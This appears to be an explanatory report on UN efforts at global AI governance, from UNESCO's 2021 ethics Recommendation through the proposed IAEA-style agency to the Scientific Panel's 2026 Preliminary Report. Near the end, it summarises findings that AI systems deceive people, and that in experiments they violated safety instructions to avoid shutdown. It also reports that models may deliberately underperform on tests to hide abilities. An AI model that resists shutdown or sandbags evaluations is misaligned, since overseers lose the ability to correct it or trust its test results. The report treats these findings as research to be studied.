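# The United Nations and global AI governance, from the UNESCO Recommendation to the Scientific Panel

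## What the UN can do about AI, and the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021

Global AI governance is the attempt by countries to agree on how people should build and use artificial intelligence, and on who is responsible for the harm it causes. Governments pursue it in groups of mostly rich countries such as the G7, in regional bodies such as the European Union, and at the United Nations, where nearly every state has a seat. The UN's work began in earnest with an ethics standard in 2021 and has since grown to include an advisory report, a general agreement on digital technology, a panel of scientists and a forum of governments. None of these gives the UN the power to inspect an AI developer or penalise a government.

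### Who can decide what

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects such as AI are not legally binding, even on governments that voted for them. Its practical power over AI comes mostly from its control of the UN's budget, which lets it set up and pay for panels and conferences. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. António Guterres, who heads the UN's staff as Secretary-General until 31 December 2026, can appoint advisers, call meetings and propose new institutions, but he cannot make rules for any state.

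UNESCO, the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is a specialised agency, which means it has its own founding treaty, budget and members and works with the UN by agreement. In 2021 both had 193 members, but UNESCO's included Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, which were not UN members, and did not include the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein, which were.

The legal force of an international document depends on its form. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature a treaty on AI that states outside Europe may also join. The Berlin think tank GPPi, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), calls it the first binding international treaty on AI. General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding, and neither is the Global Digital Compact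 of 2024. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its members, adopts recommendations as standards for governments to carry into their own laws and policies.

UNESCO can also write treaties, which it calls conventions. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) refers to Article IV, paragraph 4, of the organization's Constitution, which covers both conventions and recommendations. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, while a convention needs a two-thirds majority and then ratification state by state. Members' duties under a recommendation are procedural. Each member must submit the text to its competent authorities within a year and must report to UNESCO on what it has done. Governments write these reports themselves, and the Constitution sets no penalty for an inadequate or missing one.

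### Drafting the Recommendation

In November 2019 the General Conference chose the weaker form and asked for a draft within two years. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions in March 2020. They worked online, had a first version by May and revised it after consultations over the summer. UNESCO sent its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to governments that September, and 48 member states commented.

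Government delegates then took over. Some 300 participants, from 102 member states and 49 observers, met online in April 2021 but covered only a small part of the text. Over the following weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. Delegates approved most paragraphs one by one at a second session in June, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO (2021) announced it as the first global standard on the ethics of AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same division of labour across international "soft law" (standards without legal force), with experts, companies and campaigners contributing early and states alone negotiating the final wording.

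### What the text contains

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs. It first sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles, including proportionality, privacy, human oversight and transparency, make these values more concrete. The Recommendation then lists what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data policy, gender, education, labour and health. It does not give a single definition of AI, on the grounds that one would have to change with the technology, and instead describes systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour".

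Paragraph 26 contains the provision that drew the most attention. It states that anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim, respects human rights and rests on sound science. It adds that a human should make the final determination where a decision is hard to reverse or concerns life and death. It ends by stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people on their general conduct and treating them better or worse as a result, but the text doesn't define it or mass surveillance. A government can claim that its camera network is ordinary policing, and no UNESCO body is responsible for challenging that claim.

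The wording is firmer on human responsibility. Under paragraph 35, states should make sure that people can always trace ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system, at any stage of its life, to a person or an existing legal entity such as a company. People may hand a decision to a machine for efficiency, but they remain accountable for it. Paragraph 68 adds that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves", which would stop a company from shifting liability onto its software. Japan asked the rapporteur to note that the question of legal personality might need reopening one day. The wording is looser on life and death decisions, which people should not cede to AI "as a rule", so exceptions remain possible.

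The Recommendation gives little space to safety. Its principle of safety and security is two sentences long, and the second is mostly about access to good training data. The delegates finished a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they wrote nothing specific about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, or about developers losing control of such a model. The provision closest to later debates is probably paragraph 64, which calls on states to develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency".

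### How opposed governments accepted one text

In Natorski's account of the talks, Russia, Iran and some others defended each state's exclusive authority over AI within its borders, while a mostly Western group wanted common commitments. Natorski's earlier article, *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024), uses written positions and recordings of the debates to explain how the two camps still agreed. It attributes the agreement to "normative hybridity", roughly placing ideas from rival traditions side by side, and "normative ambiguity", choosing words that each delegation could read in its own way.

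Under paragraph 65, states should keep AI consistent with human rights law and also take full account of religious traditions and local customs, but with "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Iran and Russia tried to delete the reference to the precedence of human rights, and Russia also wanted to delete the mention of customs and traditions. The other delegates thought the balance too delicate to change. Liberal and conservative governments can now each quote the half of the sentence that suits them. Paragraph 46 is a similar compromise, affirming that states can regulate data passing through their territory provided that they comply with international law.

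Elsewhere the delegates reached agreement by weakening the wording. They kept the word "right" for privacy but removed it for access to information and for being told about algorithmic processing. They replaced "harmonizing" legal norms on AI with "developing" them. At Russia's request they added that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", which several delegations thought was already obvious. Iran wanted a passage against "unilateral coercive measures" (sanctions), but the delegates instead added the words "including through multilateralism" to the preamble.

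The rapporteur's report records some objections that did not change the text. Russia and Iran said that protection for whistle-blowers would be meaningless under their national law. Singapore objected that a call to share code or datasets, without saying who should receive them, might infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity. Russia also argued that evaluating states was not UNESCO's role. Most delegations disagreed, but they had already limited the agency's help to "interested Member States", so no government has to undergo an assessment.

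### Assessing countries and assessing systems

Two tools are meant to put the Recommendation into practice. The first, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology*, assesses a country's readiness on five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Governments volunteer for the assessment and share the work with UNESCO and often a local partner, which in India was a law firm. The team gathers figures and documents on each dimension, then consults officials, academics, companies and civil society. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026) reports more than 600 participants in India's consultations. The result is a public report with policy recommendations, which UNESCO uses to decide what help to offer next.

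In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) gave an example for each dimension:

| Dimension | Country | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Chile | Ministries lacked clear coordination on data quality and data sharing |
| Social and cultural | Senegal | Women made up fewer than 30% of students in science and technology |
| Scientific and educational | South Africa | 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a world average of roughly 44% |
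| Economic | Indonesia | Research spending stood at 0.2% of GDP |
| Technical | Kenya | 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, against 44% in towns |

Most of these findings concern what a country lacks, and only some have much to do with ethics. Knowing what is missing may well be more useful to a ministry starting from nothing.

Chile's assessment is the easiest to trace to a result. The country had adopted a national AI policy in October 2021, a month before the Recommendation, so the assessment examined whether Chile's laws, institutions and data could support it. On the legal side, the assessors found that agencies could not share information quickly and securely. UNESCO attributes several gaps to this: Chile had no policy linking AI and the environment, officials knew too little about governing technology in the public sector, and the state lacked information on how AI affects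 children, women and sexual minorities. In May 2024 the government issued an updated policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO presented both as results of its work. This is partly fair, but the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, as the EU's AI Act does and the Recommendation does not, so the assessment seems to have supplied an agenda more than a legal model.

The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system, and the Recommendation's guidance on it is mainly for public authorities. Officials should first ask whether AI is appropriate for the task. If it is, they choose the method and check whether its use would violate the state's human rights obligations, in which case the state should prohibit that use. They also consider effects on marginalised groups, workers' rights and the environment. Developers should broadly test any system that may endanger human rights before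 they release it, in real-world conditions if necessary, and monitoring continues while the system is in use. Outside reviewers take part, and the public should be able to see the assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the authority concerned.

There is less to report on the use of this second tool. A project with European Commission funding is piloting both tools in 18 countries. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation studied 2,972 companies and found that their use of impact assessments was uneven, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

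### Evidence of effect

In November 2025 UNESCO said that over 70 countries were carrying out the readiness assessment, a figure that does not separate finished reports from work in progress. UNESCO (2026) announced the launch of the report on Laos for January 2026, India's followed at a summit in New Delhi, and Kazakhstan began its assessment in May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). Outside donors pay for much of this work. In the projects that UNESCO lists, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funds work in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18, though some countries may be counted twice.

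The number of assessments shows that governments want the help, but it is harder to establish whether they behave differently afterwards. Within days of the Recommendation's adoption, IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) had already pointed out that applying it was voluntary and that the states adopting it included some known to use AI for mass surveillance. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* observed that Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text, called such technologies invasive but named no country.

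The assessments have a related weakness, because the government under review helps to produce them. El Salvador's national AI agency cooperated on a report that found the country's legal structures strong and placed it among the leaders of its region, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. The finding may still be right, and the reports on Chile and Kenya were not flattering, but readers have no independent audit to compare them with. UNESCO is also poorly placed to follow up. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), an inspection of UNESCO for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that it has no central system for tracking decisions and that this weakens accountability.

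Defenders of the Recommendation reply that it is useful to governments that had no AI law and no say in the principles being written elsewhere, even if it was never going to restrain a surveillance state. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, note that the EU's AI Act and the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, are gaining ground although most African, Asian and Latin American countries had no part in them. Such countries did take part in the UNESCO talks, and their influence shows in paragraph 23, on human interconnection, which comes from the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu. Latin American and Caribbean ministers took up the ethics of AI at summits in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024, where, as Natorski recounts, they agreed on a working group and then a roadmap.

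A common vocabulary helps officials who have to draft a first policy, so the reply is persuasive for their countries. It does not answer the objection about states that already have powerful AI industries or surveillance systems. Even for the first group, the size of the effect is uncertain. Chile had a policy before UNESCO arrived and might have written its bill anyway. A proper test would compare assessed countries with similar ones that never took part.

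### The United States and UNESCO

The United States had no vote on the Recommendation because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, during Donald Trump's first presidency. It followed the 2021 talks as an observer and rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, citing UNESCO's "divisive" social causes, its attention to the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine. The administration did not cite the Recommendation as a reason.

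Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the year after the notice, in this case on 31 December 2026. The United States is therefore still a member in early December 2026, but it has shown little sign of reversing its decision. At the end of September, a Chinese news report, 环球网's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), still listed UNESCO among the bodies the United States had announced it would leave. The same week, Lee (2026), in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, described an administration pressing ahead with its exit from organisations it accuses of exceeding their mandates, being inefficient or not adapting to US policies.

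Azoulay said in July 2025 that the departure would cost UNESCO about 8 per cent of its budget. Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) records that in October 2025 Board members were already speaking of an urgent financial problem and the effect of withdrawals. The readiness assessments may suffer less than other programmes, because so much of their funding comes from Japan, the European Commission and a private foundation. The larger loss is in coverage, since most of the leading AI developers are American and from January 2027 their government will not have to report to UNESCO on what it has done about the Recommendation.

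## The proposal for an AI agency, and what governments agreed instead

On 12 June 2023, at a press conference about online disinformation, a reporter asked António Guterres whether the UN should bring governments together on AI. He replied that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

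The United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, shows that the Secretary-General carefully hedged his support for an AI agency. He said that "only Member States can create it", not the UN's own staff. He admired the IAEA for its expertise and its regulatory functions, "even if limited". He doubted that fixed rules could work for AI, since norms written today would "probably be outdated tomorrow". He wanted governments to settle a few red lines, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and to leave the rest to codes of conduct that people could keep revising. In the meantime, he planned to set up an advisory body on AI that autumn.

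Three weeks earlier, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had made a narrower and more specific proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their release. Companies could adopt the requirements voluntarily at first, and governments could follow. The authority would concentrate on risks to human survival and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the plan would have placed little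 burden on OpenAI in 2023.

The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, chaired by Britain. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as possible models. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, ICAO sets aviation standards and audits how states apply them, and the IPCC reviews research but has no power over governments. Governments could therefore agree with Guterres while wanting bodies with different powers.

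Few governments took up the strongest version of the proposal for an AI agency. In the UN's summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Mozambique came closest, calling for an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor the use of AI. China asked for equal access for developing countries, the United States promoted its own declaration on military AI, and Britain announced a summit on AI safety. The summary records no support for an agency from any of the five permanent members.

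### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in 1957 and gives the agency the job of spreading peaceful nuclear technology and applying "safeguards", the checks against military use. The agency can inspect a country only if that country separately accepts safeguards. Most did so because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The five recognised nuclear powers, also the permanent members of the Security Council, open only the civilian sites they choose.

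A state under comprehensive safeguards declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors check the accounts, weigh and sample the material, and fit seals and cameras. For each site and period they then work out a balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

A figure well above the expected measurement error suggests that someone has diverted material. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This method can only test what a state has declared, and Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991. Since 1997 most states have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit other places as well.

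When inspectors find a breach, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the state to the Security Council. Doing so did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The board reported this in 1993, and the Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The country left the IAEA in 1994, expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the discrepancy, but governments did not agree on what to do about it. A Quartz article on OpenAI's proposal added that the agency's head had warned in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

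### Testing the comparison

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that are hard to hide. Altman and his colleagues thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make their agency workable. An inspector could compare a register of chips with the racks in a building, but it would be harder to establish what the chips had been used for, since the same hardware can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The threshold would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

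The comparison fits a finished model badly because a model is a set of files. A thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the balance above would still come to zero. Guterres told the Council that people can move AI tools around the world "leaving very little trace", and that powerful models were already available to the public. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Inspectors would therefore have to do most of their useful work before a developer trained or released a model.

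Private ownership of AI systems would not necessarily prevent international inspection. The IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear plants, in Japan for example, because the state that signed the agreement has to let the inspectors in. An AI agency would have more trouble knowing what to look for. Two competent laboratories will agree on whether a sample contains plutonium, but there is no comparable test for whether an AI model is dangerous. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council in 2023 that there were no standards or best practices for testing AI systems for misuse or safety. Researchers have built many such tests since then, but governments have not agreed on what results a model must achieve to pass.

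Consent is probably the greatest obstacle. The nuclear treaty placed more demands on countries without the bomb than on those that had it, but an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Either country could veto any penalty. Most other states could sign easily because they have little to inspect. Even a register of chips would be contentious, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese researchers and institutions, criticises such "technological blockades" and argues for a safety system centred on the UN.

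The best argument for the comparison with the IAEA holds even if AI is unlike uranium. The IAEA started with modest powers and gained the rest over forty years, so an AI agency could begin with a list of the largest data centres and a duty to report accidents. The IAEA's central bargain, technology in exchange for restraint, would give poorer countries a reason to join. Rivals can also accept inspection when both fear the alternative, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed when they drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War.

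The two superpowers, however, agreed that they wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and everyone could tell a reactor from a bomb. Governments have no such agreement about AI, and the same model can both repair software and attack it. The Advisory Body noted that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expected AI weapons to be neither. An agency that certified a laboratory while copies of its model circulated elsewhere could give people false confidence. On balance, the nuclear precedent gives reasonable support to international monitoring of very large training projects, and much less to controlling models after their release.

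### The Advisory Body and its answer

Natorski cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Guterres asked the Advisory Body, which he launched on 26 October 2023, to choose among the options. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, he selected its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from over 2,000 nominations. Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired it. The members included executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, two Chinese professors and a scholar from Moscow's diplomatic academy. All served in a personal capacity, so their agreement did not commit any government or company.

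The UN advisory body's terms of reference allowed its members to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency, but also required them to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". An interim report in December 2023 set out five principles, among them that AI governance should include everyone and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. It argued for deciding which functions the world needed before choosing an institution to copy. The members then held 18 sessions with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions. In a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries in May 2024, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially worse within 18 months. The organisers recruited respondents largely through their own networks, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in general thought.

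The Advisory Body's final report, published in September 2024, became best known for its count of the countries missing from AI governance. It looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 states and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none from the group of Western countries.

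The first of these numbers is less striking than it looks because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside that group could have taken part in all seven. The count also left out purely regional agreements, the UNESCO Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, in which the absent countries did have a say. The figure of 118 still holds for the forums where rich countries were working out their common positions.

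The members did not recommend an agency. After their consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. They said they might change their minds if there was a prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, if systems were in use that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of "superintelligence". An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

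The members warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, yet each of their conditions would be met only once a threat had largely arrived. Governments took more than a decade to get from the first nuclear weapon to a working IAEA. To keep watch for threats from AI, the members proposed a scientific panel to study when an agency might become necessary and a policy dialogue in which states could report serious incidents. They did not say how to measure whether a condition had been met, and they left governments to decide whether to open negotiations.

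They also pointed to ways of putting pressure on states without nuclear-style inspections. ICAO's standards have force because airlines need other countries to accept their aircraft. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, has no treaty behind it and relies on members reviewing one another and on the damage a poor review does to a country's reputation. Either method might work for AI companies that want to sell abroad, but would do less to restrain a government developing a model for its own use.

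### What became of the seven recommendations

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Advisory Body had published its final report only three days earlier. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, so they drew more on the experts' interim work and what they had already seen of their ideas than on the finished report.

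| What the Advisory Body proposed | What the Compact took up | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities and risks | A commitment to create one within the UN | The Scientific Panel, with 40 experts |
| Policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year | A commitment to start one alongside existing UN meetings | The Global Dialogue, first held in July 2026 |
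| Standards exchange with a register of definitions and technical standards | A call for standards bodies to work together | An online database of AI standards from the UN's telecommunication agency and its partners |
| Capacity development network to share training, computing power and data | Support for training and partnerships, but no named network | Separate programmes, such as UNESCO's readiness assessments |
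| Global Fund for AI | A request for options for voluntary financing | A report on the options, but no fund known to be operating |
| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | The working group, under a UN commission on science and technology |
| Small AI office reporting to the Secretary-General | A request for plans for an office covering all digital technology | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, since January 2025 |

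Governments agreed to the proposed panel and dialogue almost unchanged. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that the panel presented a preliminary report on 6 July 2026, the day the dialogue opened in Geneva. The new office grew out of the office of Guterres's technology envoy and coordinates UN work on digital technology in general.

The proposals that needed a lot of money fared worst. The Advisory Body had noted that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training big AI models was in a developing country. Its proposed fund would have paid for shared machines on which researchers could train small and medium-sized models, for example to advise farmers in their own language, and for data that companies had no commercial reason to collect. The Advisory Body did not promise poorer countries the most advanced computing power,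 which even rich countries struggle to buy.

Governments asked Guterres only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took this idea into account. His July 2025 report examined how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In mid-2026 the UN's progress page on the request, *Objective 5.9*, listed that report as the only completed milestone. An older donor fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), has a section for AI governance that supports the panel and the dialogue. It helps pay for meetings and reports but does not give universities in poor countries the means to train a model.

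### Why governments could accept the Compact

In the Compact's section on AI, governments recognised the need for "a balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" in which all countries have full and equal representation. They promised to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems, and to help developing countries build and govern them. Their firmest commitments were to set up the panel and the dialogue. In Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024), UN News called the Compact the first truly worldwide agreement on the international regulation of AI. This overstates the Compact's role, because UNESCO's members had adopted their Recommendation three years earlier and the Compact does not regulate any developer.

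The UN General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (resolution 79/1, 2024) without a vote, after a dispute over a proposed amendment. Russia, supported by Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria, wanted the Pact to state that the UN should not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Argentina then dissociated itself from the Pact. The amendment applied to the whole Pact, and neither it nor Argentina's objection was specifically about AI.

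Governments that disagreed about much else could accept a panel and a dialogue because neither could compel them to do anything. The General Assembly could create both by resolution, while an agency with inspectors would have needed a treaty, a permanent budget and national laws giving the inspectors access to private laboratories. Developing countries gained a place in a discussion that had mostly taken place without them, and the United States and China kept control over their own companies.

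Excluding military AI also made agreement easier. A July 2025 draft of the resolution to set up the two bodies, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited their work to "the non-military domain". A discussion forum can observe that limit by leaving military AI off its agenda. Inspectors would find that harder, because armed forces and civilian customers may use the same model, and a government would have to decide how much of its military work to let them see.

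Even with so little at stake, governments took most of a year to agree on the details. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations began in January 2025, and delegates had reached a fifth reading of the first draft by 12 May. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 on 26 August.

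## The Scientific Panel: how it is chosen, what it found and how independent it is

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, according to its records. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Advisory Body had recommended a year earlier. It gave the panel's 40 members the narrow job of reviewing and summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They have no power under the resolution to inspect a company or demand its data.

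### Selection and terms of work

The UN Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and recommends 40 of them for the General Assembly to appoint. He must balance expertise, discipline, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. The Assembly's resolution does not oblige the UN to publish these disclosures or to exclude anyone because of them.

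The call for applications ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Guterres chose 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. Eight are from Africa, and two each are from the United States, China and Germany.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States regarded the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate, but two Americans serve on it because members sit in a personal capacity and do not need their government's support. Euronews (2026) quoted Guterres as saying that the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. The members' terms run until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's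 *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

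Each year the members must write one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can report that AI developers design most safety tests themselves, for example, but are not supposed to tell governments to pass a law about it. They present the report at the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs may also hold a discussion with the General Assembly up to twice a year. Between reports, the members can publish thematic briefs on subjects of their choice.

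The panel's members may not study military AI. In a June 2025 draft from the UN General Assembly, the words "non-military domain" described only the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. By July, diplomats had extended this limit to the panel's own activities, and the limit stayed in the final text. The members therefore leave out autonomous weapons and the possibility that an army might use AI to make a biological weapon, though they can consider whether a private group might do so.

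### How it differs from the climate panel

The Panel is usually compared with the IPCC, which assesses research on climate change. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments take part in the IPCC's work throughout, while scientists assess the evidence and write the drafts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that governments also approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

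| | Climate panel (IPCC) | Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments help to define them | The members, within the terms of the resolution |
| Who approves the summary | Governments | The members |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who writes the rules of procedure | A meeting of all member governments | The co-chairs and vice-chairs |

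Governments disagreed during the negotiations about how independent of them the AI panel should be. Oweke, who then represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, says the bloc wanted a loose link that would let governments guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The "due consideration" for nominations looks like what remained of the bloc's request. Governments also could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they left the panel to write its own rules.

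Both sides had a reasonable case. A government that has approved a sentence in an IPCC summary will find it awkward to dismiss it later, and no government has made such a commitment to the AI panel's findings. But approval is slow, and Oweke notes that it has become harder as climate change has become more political. A six-year AI assessment published in 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT was released.

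Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states could filter the AI panel's reports as they filter the IPCC's summaries. Formally, states cannot, since the resolution gives them no draft to approve and the UN states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

### The Preliminary Report

The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026. The members had about three months to write it, and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report covers seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance.

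The panel's main idea is the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may miss their chance to act. For example, one study found that jobs for Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel suggests that institutions may explain the difference. A government that waited for economists to settle the matter could miss the years when retraining would help most.

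The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. Most governments therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt.

The panel's starkest passages are about deception and loss of control. It defines deception as systematically misleading people, or other AI systems, about what a system knows, plans or can do. It cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These experiments show what models can do under particular conditions, but are much weaker evidence of how often they do it in ordinary use. The panel adds that models may recognise when they are being tested, and could then perform badly on purpose to hide a dangerous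 ability. If so, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. The panel concludes that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, will follow instructions.

Much of the report is about more everyday matters. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In a Turkish trial with nearly a thousand pupils, those using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than their classmates in mathematics practice but worse in a later test without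 it. A tutoring system that gave hints reduced this harm.

The panel acknowledges that it does not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how far AI raises the risk that a private group could deliberately start a pandemic. It found over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but little evidence about which work.

### The problem of pace

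Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions that researchers wrote to be hard for general-purpose AI. In July the panel reported that the top score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools during the test. The panel did not state whether the model that scored 45% had tools, so part of the gap may come from a difference in test set-up. Even so, a minister who relied on the July figure in December would have had a poor idea of what the best models could do.

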